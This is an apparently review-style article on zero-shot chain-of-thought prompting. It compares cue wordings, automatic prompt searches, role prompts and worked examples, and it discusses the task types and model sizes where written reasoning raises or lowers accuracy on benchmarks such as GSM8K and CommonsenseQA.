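| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Encouraging | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Encouraging | 70.3 |
| Let's think | Encouraging | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Encouraging | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | Encouraging | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misdirecting | 18.8 |
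| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misdirecting | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misdirecting | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misdirecting | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |
| No cue | – | 17.7 |

None of the seven misdirecting or irrelevant sentences raised the model's score much above the 17.7% it got with no cue. Each replaced the cue in the same procedure, so the gain depends on a sentence that leads the model to reason in steps, rather than on adding text or calling the model twice.

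The cue does not have to ask for steps. "First," comes from work on robots, where a language model lists the actions needed to carry out an instruction. It never mentions thinking, yet it scored within 1.4 points of "Let's think step by step", a difference of about eight problems. "Let's think" scored 20 points lower than "First,". This fits the view that the model continues the text it has, since a step almost has to follow "First,", while almost anything can follow "Let's think".

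The cue's lead over the next few sentences in the table is uncertain. With 600 problems, chance can move a score near 79% by about three points either way, and Kojima and colleagues ran this test on only one benchmark and one model. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell proposed the fourth sentence in the table but did not score it. In this test, it raised the score by more than 54 points.

### Letting a model search for the cue

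Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better sentences automatically. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had language models propose instructions and then kept the ones that scored best, a method they call Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). To improve on the cue, they collected solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step" and threw out those with wrong answers. They then looked for the sentence starting with "Let's" that made the remaining solutions most probable:

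T* = argmax<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(Z<sub>i</sub> | X<sub>i</sub>, T)

Here X<sub>i</sub> is a question, Z<sub>i</sub> is a correct solution to it and T is a candidate cue. The search selected "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." With this cue, text-davinci-002 solved 82.0% of MultiArith and 43.0% of GSM8K, which is 3.3 and 2.3 points more than with the original cue, or about 20 and 30 more problems. The search favors cues that resemble the original because it scores them against text that the original produced.

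Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, judged candidate instructions by the answers they led to. In their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), one model writes instructions and another tests them. The first model is given three sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far, listed with their scores in ascending order, and is prompted to write an instruction that scores higher. It produces up to eight candidates per round. The second model then answers about 260 GSM8K training problems with each candidate, and the scores go into the next round's prompt.

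The best-known prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared in round 107, after up to about 850 candidates. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set for two Google models, PaLM 2-L (pretrained, without instruction tuning) and text-bison (instruction-tuned).

| Cue | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 | 59.1 |
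| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues' sentence | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Best sentence from the search | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The sentence that Zhou and colleagues found scored higher than the cue on text-davinci-002 but 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L. A cue found by search may therefore work well only on the model used in the search. PaLM 2-L was also sensitive to changes in wording that a person would hardly notice. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that sentence with the cue, scored 49.4%.

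The phrase "step by step" was not essential either. "Break this down." scored 79.9%, and "Let's do the math!", from round 6, scored 78.2% on the training problems. About a hundred rounds later, the deep-breath sentence scored 80.2% on the same problems. That two-point difference is about five problems out of 260, so most of the search may not have improved accuracy.

Yang and colleagues report the sentence with the highest test score for each pair of models, which favors the search, since each hand-written cue had only one try. Luck on the test set is unlikely to explain the deep-breath result, because its training and test scores were the same. On text-bison, the best sentence, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", beat the plain cue by only 4.1 points, about half the lead on PaLM 2-L. The gap between no cue and the best cue was 12 points on text-bison, compared with 46 on PaLM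 2-L.

### Asking for a plan

Other researchers designed cues by studying the model's errors. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) lists three weaknesses of the plain cue: calculation errors, missing steps and misunderstood questions. To address them, it proposes a cue that asks the model to plan how to divide the task into subtasks and then carry out the plan. Across ten datasets, the more detailed version, PS+, outperformed earlier zero-shot prompts, and on several arithmetic sets it did about as well as few-shot CoT.

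Planning first has been less reliable on newer models. *Diverge to Induce Prompting* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) compared the plain cue with Strategic Chain-of-Thought, a related method in which the model names a strategy before it reasons. The comparison used BIG-Bench Hard and 20 models, counting two settings of Grok 3 Mini separately. The strategy-first prompt did better on 10 models, worse on 9 and the same on one. Its largest gain was 1.5 points and its largest loss was 7.4, and on average it did slightly worse than the plain cue. Most of BIG-Bench Hard is not arithmetic, which limits the comparison with *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*.

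Chen and colleagues had more success with a longer procedure, in which the model proposes five approaches, drafts a plan for each, merges the drafts into one plan and then answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, this beat the plain cue on all 20 models, by 0.6 to 6.7 points. On Meta's Llama 4 Scout, it reached 84.46% with about 1,560 output tokens per question, compared with 77.74% and about 380 tokens for the plain cue. But a majority vote over five ordinary chains reached 84.41% on the same model with about 1,880 tokens, so the procedure's main advantage over repeated sampling there was using somewhat fewer tokens. On the larger Llama 4 Maverick, it beat the five-chain vote by 0.7 points.

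### Giving the model a role

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested cues that tell the model it is an expert, such as a mathematician, and ask it to use that expertise to think step by step. The study covered 20 models, seven benchmarks and eight roles, with the role text placed before the question, after it, or split around it. For most open models, the researchers asked each model 100 times which roles on the list suited a benchmark, then tested the two most frequent answers. In another version, the model could name any role.

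Reported gains reached 44 points over both baselines, but the effect was much smaller on GSM8K. There, the role cue beat the plain cue on 15 of the 20 models, with an average change of about one point across all 20. Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.2 points for GPT-4.1 to a gain of 4.1 for a 2-billion-parameter IBM model.

Even that average makes the roles look better than they are, because the main results include only the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark. The researchers tried all 24 combinations with GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K. Seven beat the plain cue's 87.04%, one tied and sixteen did worse, for an average of about 86.5%. The best role, a literacy specialist, scored 87.79%, which was still below the 89.16% the model scored with no cue at all.

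The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on AQuA-RAT. Its accuracy was 20.9% with no cue, 23.2% with the plain cue and 67.3% with a role. The first two scores are close to chance and seem too low for a model that solved 85% of GSM8K problems with the plain cue. The scoring program probably failed to extract most of the model's answers until the role changed how they were written. Formatting may also explain why the smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA-RAT as an expert poet, far below chance.

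The position of a role prompt could matter more than the role itself. GPT-4o, told that it was a physician, scored 79.1% on AQuA-RAT when the role came before the question and 40.6% when it came after. Khan and colleagues recommend tuning the position for each model and task. This is reasonable, but anyone who does so on a test set of 254 questions will partly be selecting for chance differences in scores.

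### How much do sensible wordings differ?

Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, found smaller differences. They gave six models 198 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions on science, medicine and everyday knowledge, using a direct prompt and nine reasoning prompts. These included the plain cue, Zhou and colleagues' sentence in two positions, and new prompts, such as ones that asked the model to rephrase the question first or write a dialogue between a professor and a student.

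Hebenstreit et al. scored the results with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement with the answer key, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On GPT-4, the direct prompt scored 0.71, the plain cue 0.80 and Zhou and colleagues' sentence 0.83, while the other reasoning prompts scored between 0.74 and 0.79. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the differences are too small to distinguish the two best cues or most of the others. Averaged over all six models, the direct prompt scored 0.49 and the nine reasoning prompts 0.47 to 0.54. These averages only weakly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning prompts significantly improve performance.

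None of their questions were arithmetic, where written steps help most, so a small effect of wording is less surprising. Wording could still make a large difference on individual models. The older davinci-002 scored 0.42 with the plain cue and 0.53 with Zhou and colleagues' sentence.

The studies are easier to reconcile if the cue works mainly by getting the model to write out steps. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so a small change in wording can change the kind of text that follows. An instruction-tuned model often explains its answer anyway, so the wording matters less. Instruction tuning alone does not guarantee this, since text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned and still scored 17.5% after the remark about a restaurant. The wording of the request for a direct answer also affects the measured gain, because it changes the baseline.

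### Worked examples in 2022

Worked examples were the main alternative to the cue from the start. Kojima and colleagues compared the two on text-davinci-002, using the eight examples that Wei and colleagues had written.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Two examples, answers only | 33.7 | 15.6 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
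| The cue | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two worked examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight worked examples, each answer starting with the cue | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Examples that gave only answers helped a little, and two helped as much as eight. The cue alone did far better. Eight worked examples did better still, solving about 86 more problems than the cue on MultiArith and 105 more on GSM8K, but two worked examples did no better than the cue on GSM8K. The choice of worked examples mattered little on MultiArith, where accuracy was 89.2% with one half of the set and 90.5% with the other.

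The cue and the worked examples also led to different mistakes. After the cue, the model sometimes rephrased the question instead of reasoning, or kept going after reaching the right answer. With worked examples, it tended to fail when a single step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4. The examples all end in a stated answer, which also shows the model when to stop, so part of their advantage may not come from better reasoning.

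PaLM scored about 14 points higher on GSM8K with worked examples than with the cue alone. With self-consistency voting, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

### Examples from the wrong task and examples with wrong reasoning

Kojima and colleagues also gave the model worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and then asked it arithmetic questions.

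| Benchmark | Direct answer | Examples from CommonsenseQA | The cue | Examples from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (multiple choice) | 22.4 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |
| MultiArith (a number) | 17.7 | 27.0 | 78.7 | 88.2 |

The last figure is lower than the 93.0% that the same paper reports for eight worked examples on MultiArith, but the pattern is the same with either number. On MultiArith, the model scored more than 50 points lower with examples from the wrong task than with the cue alone.

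Kojima and colleagues conclude that the model uses examples mostly to pick up the answer format, because mismatched examples did less harm on AQuA-RAT, where the answers are also letters. The mismatched examples produced 86% of the cue's gain on AQuA-RAT and 15% on MultiArith, but they raised accuracy by nearly the same amount on both, 9.5 and 9.3 points. The percentages differ almost entirely because the cue raised accuracy much more on MultiArith, so this is weaker evidence about format than it seems.

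Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which reported that worked examples with logically invalid reasoning raised accuracy almost as much as valid ones. This suggests that the examples show the model what kind of text to write, some steps and then an answer, and that the model supplies the reasoning itself. If it learned how to reason from the examples, the invalid ones should have taught it to reason badly.

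This does not conflict with Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that one false calculation can ruin a small model's answer. Their false calculation was in the solution to the problem being solved, where later steps build on it. An error in a worked example belongs to a different problem, so nothing in the new problem depends on it.

### Worked examples and recent models

By 2024, worked examples no longer clearly outperformed the cue. Stechly and colleagues got slightly better results from the cue than from examples on two of three symbolic puzzles with GPT-4-Turbo, and Sprague and colleagues found similar results with and without examples. The most detailed study, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025), tested instruction-tuned open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the full test sets of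 GSM8K and MATH.

All their prompts, including those with worked examples, contained the instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. They therefore tested what worked examples add to the cue, and did not compare the cue with examples alone.

Cheng and colleagues first found that a scoring problem made prompts with examples look better than they were. Two widely used evaluation tools, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer. Without examples, a model often puts its answer in a box and then keeps writing. In one reply, the box contained the correct answer, 6, but the program extracted 12. Examples reduced this problem because the model copied the way they ended. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the prompt without examples beat all the others. That comparison was uneven because they corrected only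 the scores without examples, but they applied the correction to every prompt in later tests.

They also blanked out parts of the examples to see which had helped under the old scoring. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then the questions and the reasoning, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage until it matched that of the prompt without examples. The closing phrase still helped when almost nothing else remained, which supports their view that the examples mainly set the answer format.

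With corrected scoring, most of seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data did no better than the cue alone, and many did worse. The methods included choosing at random, choosing problems with more steps and choosing a varied set. Prompts with a different number of examples occasionally beat the cue alone by about 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K, or two or three questions. On MATH, nearly all prompts with examples did worse than the cue alone.

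Cheng and colleagues counted the GSM8K questions that Llama 3.1 8B missed with and without eight worked examples. It missed 91 questions in both conditions, 92 only without the examples and 91 only with them. The totals differ by one question, but the examples changed the outcome on 183, about 14% of the test. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the totals by 13 or 14 questions, or about one percentage point. The result therefore rules out a large benefit from the examples for this model, but not a benefit of about one point.

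Worked examples still clearly raised the accuracy of older and weaker models such as Llama 2 7B, Qwen 7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did best without examples, though it is much smaller than Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Training seems to matter more here than size, and the result is consistent with the large gains on text-davinci-002 in 2022.

To test whether the usual examples were too easy for strong models, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes long chains with frequent checks. The new examples worked better than the usual ones and, in a few settings, better than the cue alone. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B gained on MATH from six examples by Qwen2.5-Max. In most settings, though, the cue alone did as well with a much shorter prompt.

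They then damaged the examples by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy mostly stayed the same on the Qwen2.5 models, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. Together with the results for invalid reasoning, this is good evidence that strong models do not learn how to solve these problems from the examples.

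Cheng and colleagues go further and say that the models largely ignore the examples, citing attention maps in which Qwen2.5-7B gives little weight to the example text. Their main map is thin evidence because it covers one attention head in the last layer on one question, although maps averaged over the heads in every layer look similar. The 183 changed outcomes show that the examples do affect what a model writes. The examples seem to lead it to a different solution without teaching it anything, and its answers are correct about as often as before.

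Their explanation is that recent models have already seen so much step-by-step reasoning in pretraining and later training that worked examples are no longer necessary. This is plausible and fits the results for older models, but they did not test it by varying the training data. They also tested only mathematics and leave open what examples can do for reasoning models.

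## On which tasks and models does the cue fail?

The cue raises scores mainly on tasks that involve calculation or following formal rules. It adds little on most other tasks and lowers accuracy on some. In 2022 it failed on small models whatever the task, but small models trained since then gain as much from it as large ones, and sometimes more.

### Gains by type of task

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and collected results from the 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers on the same model and dataset. These papers contain 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts of one kind, Sprague and colleagues used the best one, which could include worked examples. Their averages therefore describe chain-of-thought prompting in general rather than the cue alone.

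A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as coin flips and word sorting, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On everything else, including commonsense questions, translation and text classification, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with a chain of thought, a difference that Sprague and colleagues do not count as a success. A chain of thought also uses more computation, and a fair comparison would give direct answers the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

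Several of the largest gains outside the three categories came from tasks with a hidden calculation. BIG-Bench Hard's Navigate task mostly requires counting steps, though it looks like a test of spatial reasoning. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios require two judgments, which the model then has to combine. A hidden calculation doesn't explain a few of the gains, such as the one on a set of questions about how strongly a speaker is committed to a claim.

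The papers in this survey date from 2023 and mostly cover older models, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 newer ones, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets without worked examples. They checked that the models answered the direct prompt right away, and on average the answer started within about the first 60 characters of the reply. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the models.

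| Type of task | Example datasets | Direct answer | With the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission questions | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, school science questions | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |

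The average gain on mathematical tasks is probably too low. It includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which every model scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt. Guessing among four options would give about the same score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better on GPQA than Llama 2 7B, so something probably went wrong in the test. Without GPQA, the average gain would be about 37 points.

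In the first three categories, Sprague and colleagues compared the two prompts on 13 datasets for each of the 14 models. Chain of thought did significantly better in 59 of the 182 comparisons, under a strict threshold adjusted for the number of tests. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro, and ten were on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts.

### The equals sign

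MMLU covers subjects from law to medicine, so a gain there need not come from better calculation. To find out where the gain came from, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which questions a chain of thought would help with. The classifier led them to a single feature, whether the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign, which predicted this as well as the full classifier did.

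"To CoT or Not to CoT?" reports that as much as 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 94%. Chain of thought added about 17 points on the 10.6% of MMLU questions with an equals sign and 0.1 points on the rest. But the share varied widely across the 14 models, from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro, where about 40% of questions contain equations, the median was about 89%.

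The equals sign is therefore a good indicator of where most of the gain comes from, but the claim in the paper's introduction that the gain appears "only on the math slices" is too strong. The equals sign may appear only in the model's reply, so someone deciding whether to add the cue would have to guess from the question whether the model will write an equation.

### What counts as a symbolic problem

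Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted translation into a formal system, such as arithmetic, first-order logic or a planning language. In their notation, a function f turns the question q into a formal expression S, and a solver works out the answer:

S = f(q)

answer = solve(S)

For the baker's problem, S is 4 × 12 − 29 and the solver returns 19. The paper's example of a non-symbolic problem, from CommonsenseQA, asks where on a river someone could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. A person could invent a formal system in which the answer, "waterfall", follows from the question, but there is no standard one.

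They treat the difference as a matter of degree and place MuSR, a set of long stories with questions, in the middle. Its murder mysteries follow a formal rule that the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. But the model has to judge from the story whether, for example, an old quarrel amounts to a motive. On these mysteries, the cue raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 69.6% to 73.6%, so it can help even when a problem is only partly formal.

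On MuSR's team allocation problems, in which the model assigns people to jobs, the cue lowered accuracy on 10 of the 14 models, and by 2.6 points on average across all 14, even though the problems have a formal core. Some models did much better with one worked example. Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2% with the cue and 89.2% with the example, and Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 48.8% to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step of the derivation is complicated to describe in a prompt and clearer in an example. This is an exception to the finding that worked examples add little for recent models, and it suggests that they still help when the question does not make the required procedure obvious.

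Logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, are harder to classify under this definition. In one, six of eight students give reports over three days, subject to rules such as "Neither Olivia nor Robert can give an afternoon report." A program could check each proposed schedule against these rules, so the puzzle seems to qualify as symbolic, but Sprague and colleagues list it under soft reasoning. Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 25.9% with direct answers and 28.0% with the cue. Guessing among the five options would give 20%.

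One of their sample replies suggests why. Llama 3.1 70B went through all five schedules and chose the right one, but it failed to notice that one rejected schedule put Robert in the afternoon and another put Olivia there. The cue made the model write out a check of each option, but the checks were unreliable. A formal translation makes a gain possible, but the model must still be able to carry out the steps.

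### Commonsense questions

The cue lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues report a drop from 68.8% to 64.6%, and a larger drop, from 72.6% to 64.0%, with the plain trigger "The answer is". The result on StrategyQA, the other commonsense set, was unclear because the cue's 42-point gain disappeared when the plain trigger raised the baseline.

In later tests by Sprague and colleagues, the cue lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA for 9 of 14 models, with an average loss of 1.3 points. On StrategyQA, it raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, although GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did slightly worse. Written steps thus seem to help a little when a question requires several facts, and to have no effect or do slight harm when it requires a single judgment.

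Kojima and colleagues argue that the scores understate the cue's effect, because the written reasoning was often sensible even when the answer was wrong. They read 50 correct and 50 incorrect replies to CommonsenseQA questions. Of the incorrect replies, 62% contained a commonsense mistake, 28% a logical mistake and none a factual mistake. In one reply, the model reasoned that a well-used toy car is likely to be in a child's room, which is in a house, and answered "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model gave when it answered directly.

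That example supports their point, since few people would call the reasoning absurd. It also shows how extra steps can hurt. The question asks for the best of several acceptable answers, and each step took the model further from the most natural one.

Some replies listed several answers without choosing one. Asked where a man who watched nesting birds through binoculars might be, the model answered the sky or the countryside, when the correct answer was a forest. Of the 50 replies scored as correct, 11 had faulty reasoning. Most of these were scored as correct because the model listed several options and the scoring program took the first, which happened to be right.

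### Errors in the arithmetic chains

Kojima and colleagues also examined errors on MultiArith, using 50 wrong answers after the cue and all 42 wrong answers after worked examples. Five of the 50 contained one unnecessary step, compared with one of the 42. In one problem, 15 people eat at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and the 8 children eat free. The model correctly worked out that the 7 adults would pay $35, then added the 8 children and answered $43.

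Another 20% of the wrong answers after the cue fell outside the main categories. In some of these, the model only restated the question. Asked about a line where 12 people are waiting, 10 leave and 15 join, it repeated these facts and answered 15 without doing any arithmetic. Other replies misread the question or ran out of tokens. Calculation mistakes made up 8% of errors after the cue, compared with 26% after worked examples, possibly because the examples led the model to combine several operations in a single step, while the cue led it to write more, smaller steps.

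The cue can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly, even when overall accuracy rises. On GSM8K, the cue raised PaLM's accuracy from 12.5% to 43.0%, but 4.8% of the questions went from right to wrong. These were more than a third of the questions PaLM had answered correctly without the cue, though it gained about seven for each one it lost. In one of the lost questions, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour. She has one hour left, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour. PaLM gave this answer without the cue, but with the cue it divided the remaining 6 miles by the target speed, got an hour and a half, and answered 4. Some of the other losses were not reasoning errors, because the cue sometimes made PaLM output only line breaks.

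### Small models in 2022 and since

In 2022, the cue worked only on very large models. Kojima and colleagues tested it on MultiArith with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and OPT (13 billion), and all three scored between 2% and 4% with or without it. The original GPT-3 also stayed near 2% at 6.7 billion parameters, but rose from 3.3% to 19.0% at 175 billion. Instruction tuning alone did not make a smaller model respond to the cue, as the instruction-tuned T0 (11 billion) went only from 2.8% to 3.2%.

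Kojima and colleagues also tested three sizes of PaLM on GSM8K, and Sprague and colleagues tested newer models on it two years later. The table shows both sets of results. The prompts and scoring rules were not identical, but the differences in the results are too large to be explained by that.

| Model | Direct answer | With the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM 62B | 7.0 | 10.5 | +3.5 |
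| PaLM 540B | 12.5 | 43.0 | +30.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9 | 29.6 | +22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 | 59.2 | +49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 85.4 | +66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.9 | 89.2 | +64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 95.8 | +37.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 96.1 | +33.9 |

PaLM 8B scored 2.4% with the cue, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, scored 85.4%, twice as much as the largest PaLM. Qwen3-8B has since reached about 93% on the same benchmark. Larger models used to gain more from the cue, but this pattern has partly reversed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can answer more than half of the questions directly, which leaves less room for the cue to help, while small models still need the written steps.

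Changes in training are the most likely explanation for the rise from 2% to 85%. Sprague and colleagues note that developers now include many step-by-step answers in post-training, so models such as Llama 3.1 write out their reasoning by default. The 2022 models had little or none of this training. Some of the improvement may also come from GSM8K questions in the training text, but accuracy dropped by only a few points in tests with newly written problems, far too little to explain the rise.

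After the newer training, the cue still helped only on some types of task. With the cue, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4 points lower on CommonsenseQA (68.5% versus 74.9%) but 66.9 points higher on GSM8K.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

People do worse on some tasks when they deliberate. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used such tasks to look for similar failures in models. In one task, the model sees sample strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar and then judges whether new strings fit it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points lower on this task than GPT-4o did with direct answers. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that written reasoning caused the whole drop.

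Extra reasoning still hurts newer models on some questions. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions with built-in traps, compares models with and without an extended reasoning mode. The extra reasoning helped on questions about what a speaker means, where the first, literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase, where the first answer was sometimes right and longer reasoning led the model away from it.

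The same split appears in questions about what other people believe. On MuSR's object placement problems, which ask where a character would look for something, the cue raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.3% to 67.6%. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, longer reasoning on such tasks is associated with failure. Ambiguous stories led to long searches and harmful self-corrections. This correlation is weak evidence, since harder questions lead to both longer chains and more mistakes. Stronger evidence is that capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem. Performance was best with a moderate amount of reasoning, so these results do not support returning to direct answers.

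According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much text as other models for almost no improvement. Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues, as summarized in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), attribute it to errors that accumulate with each step, at a rate that depends on how hard the steps are. They also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limits on attention.

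The largest recent loss from written reasoning is in formal logic, where writing out the steps ought to help. In *Boule or Baguette?* (Kempner Institute, 2026), Tong and Çakar compare models that write out their reasoning with models that answer directly, using more than 23 million logic statements. Written reasoning helped when the problems were varied and took only a few steps. When the problems had little variety and took many steps, the direct models did better by up to 50 points. Tong and Çakar suggest that a long reasoning trace dilutes the information the model needs for its answer.

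Tong and Çakar's result is hard to reconcile with the coin puzzle, which also has little variety and long chains. The cue raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on coin flips by 39 points, averaged over short and long puzzles. One difference is that a coin puzzle needs only the current state of the coin and the next person's action, so the model can ignore most of what it has written, while in a proof it may have to find one relevant statement among hundreds. Tong and Çakar also compare different models rather than two prompts for the same model, and most of the other 2026 results concern long reasoning modes. These results are a reason for caution about how much reasoning to ask for, but only indirect evidence about a cue that produces a few sentences.

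### Biased and harmful answers

The cue can also make models more likely to give stereotyped or harmful answers. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022), Shaikh and colleagues found this effect on questions about social stereotypes and requests for harmful information. Kojima and colleagues had expected some risk of this kind, noting that prompting draws on patterns in a model's training text, including its biases.

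Shaikh and colleagues also found that the problem grew with model size but shrank as models became better at following instructions. Later models are better at following instructions but often larger, so these results cannot settle whether the cue still has this effect. A developer would have to test for it in each new model.

### Planning puzzles

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs, in which the solver rearranges blocks into a required configuration. Stechly and colleagues used an especially easy version, with 3 to 20 blocks that all start on the table and a single stack as the goal. The solution is to find the bottom block and put the others on it in the stated order. Each added block takes two actions, picking it up and stacking it, so a 20-block stack takes 38. The researchers converted each reply into a formal plan and used a program to check that every action was legal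 and the plan reached the goal.

The table gives the percentage of the 261 problems solved. The last column shows the result when the prompt also contained worked examples of this kind of stacking.

| Model | Direct answer | With the cue | With worked stacking examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 19.1 | 21.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.96 | 10.34 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4 | 3.83 | 4.98 | 59.3 |

With the cue, GPT-4-Turbo solved about five more problems than with the direct prompt, GPT-4 three more and Claude 3 Opus one more. Worked examples helped much more than the cue, but only when they closely matched the problem. With more general examples, which showed how each action changed the state of the blocks, GPT-4-Turbo solved 15.3% of the problems, fewer than with the direct prompt. Accuracy also fell quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, which had two or three blocks.

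The cue may fail on planning tasks partly because a plan is already a list of steps, and each step the model writes becomes input for the next. The cue can add more in arithmetic, where a direct answer is a single number and the model has to do all the intermediate work without writing it down.

The low scores themselves are out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) finds that the strongest models now compete with specialized planning programs, which solved every problem in the tests by Stechly and colleagues. Its benchmark includes Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks, and the largest are many times the size of the stacks GPT-4 failed on.

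The newer models did not achieve their results through the cue. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), which examines whether models find the best possible plans, uses a Blocksworld prompt that contains the formal rules, a solved example and an instruction to give only the plan.

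## How does the cue compare with fine-tuning on the same tasks?

Fine-tuning a small model beats adding the cue to a large one on narrow puzzles such as coin flips. On varied word problems, a large model with the cue did much better than the small fine-tuned models of 2022. Newer training methods work across mathematics in general and have raised scores far beyond what a prompt alone achieves.

The cue needs no training questions, while the result of fine-tuning depends on what the model trains on. For the baker's problem, training on answers alone gives the model the question and the answer, 19. Training on written solutions gives it the whole calculation, 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 29 = 19. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts that end in 19 more likely.

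### Three scores on GSM8K

Kojima and colleagues report that text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% on GSM8K with the cue. They compare this with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 33% after fine-tuning on written solutions and 55% with an added verifier.

Cobbe and colleagues developed both methods using about 7,500 training problems with human-written solutions. Their verifier is a second model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. To train it, they had a fine-tuned GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. On a test problem, the fine-tuned model again writes 100 solutions, and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the output.

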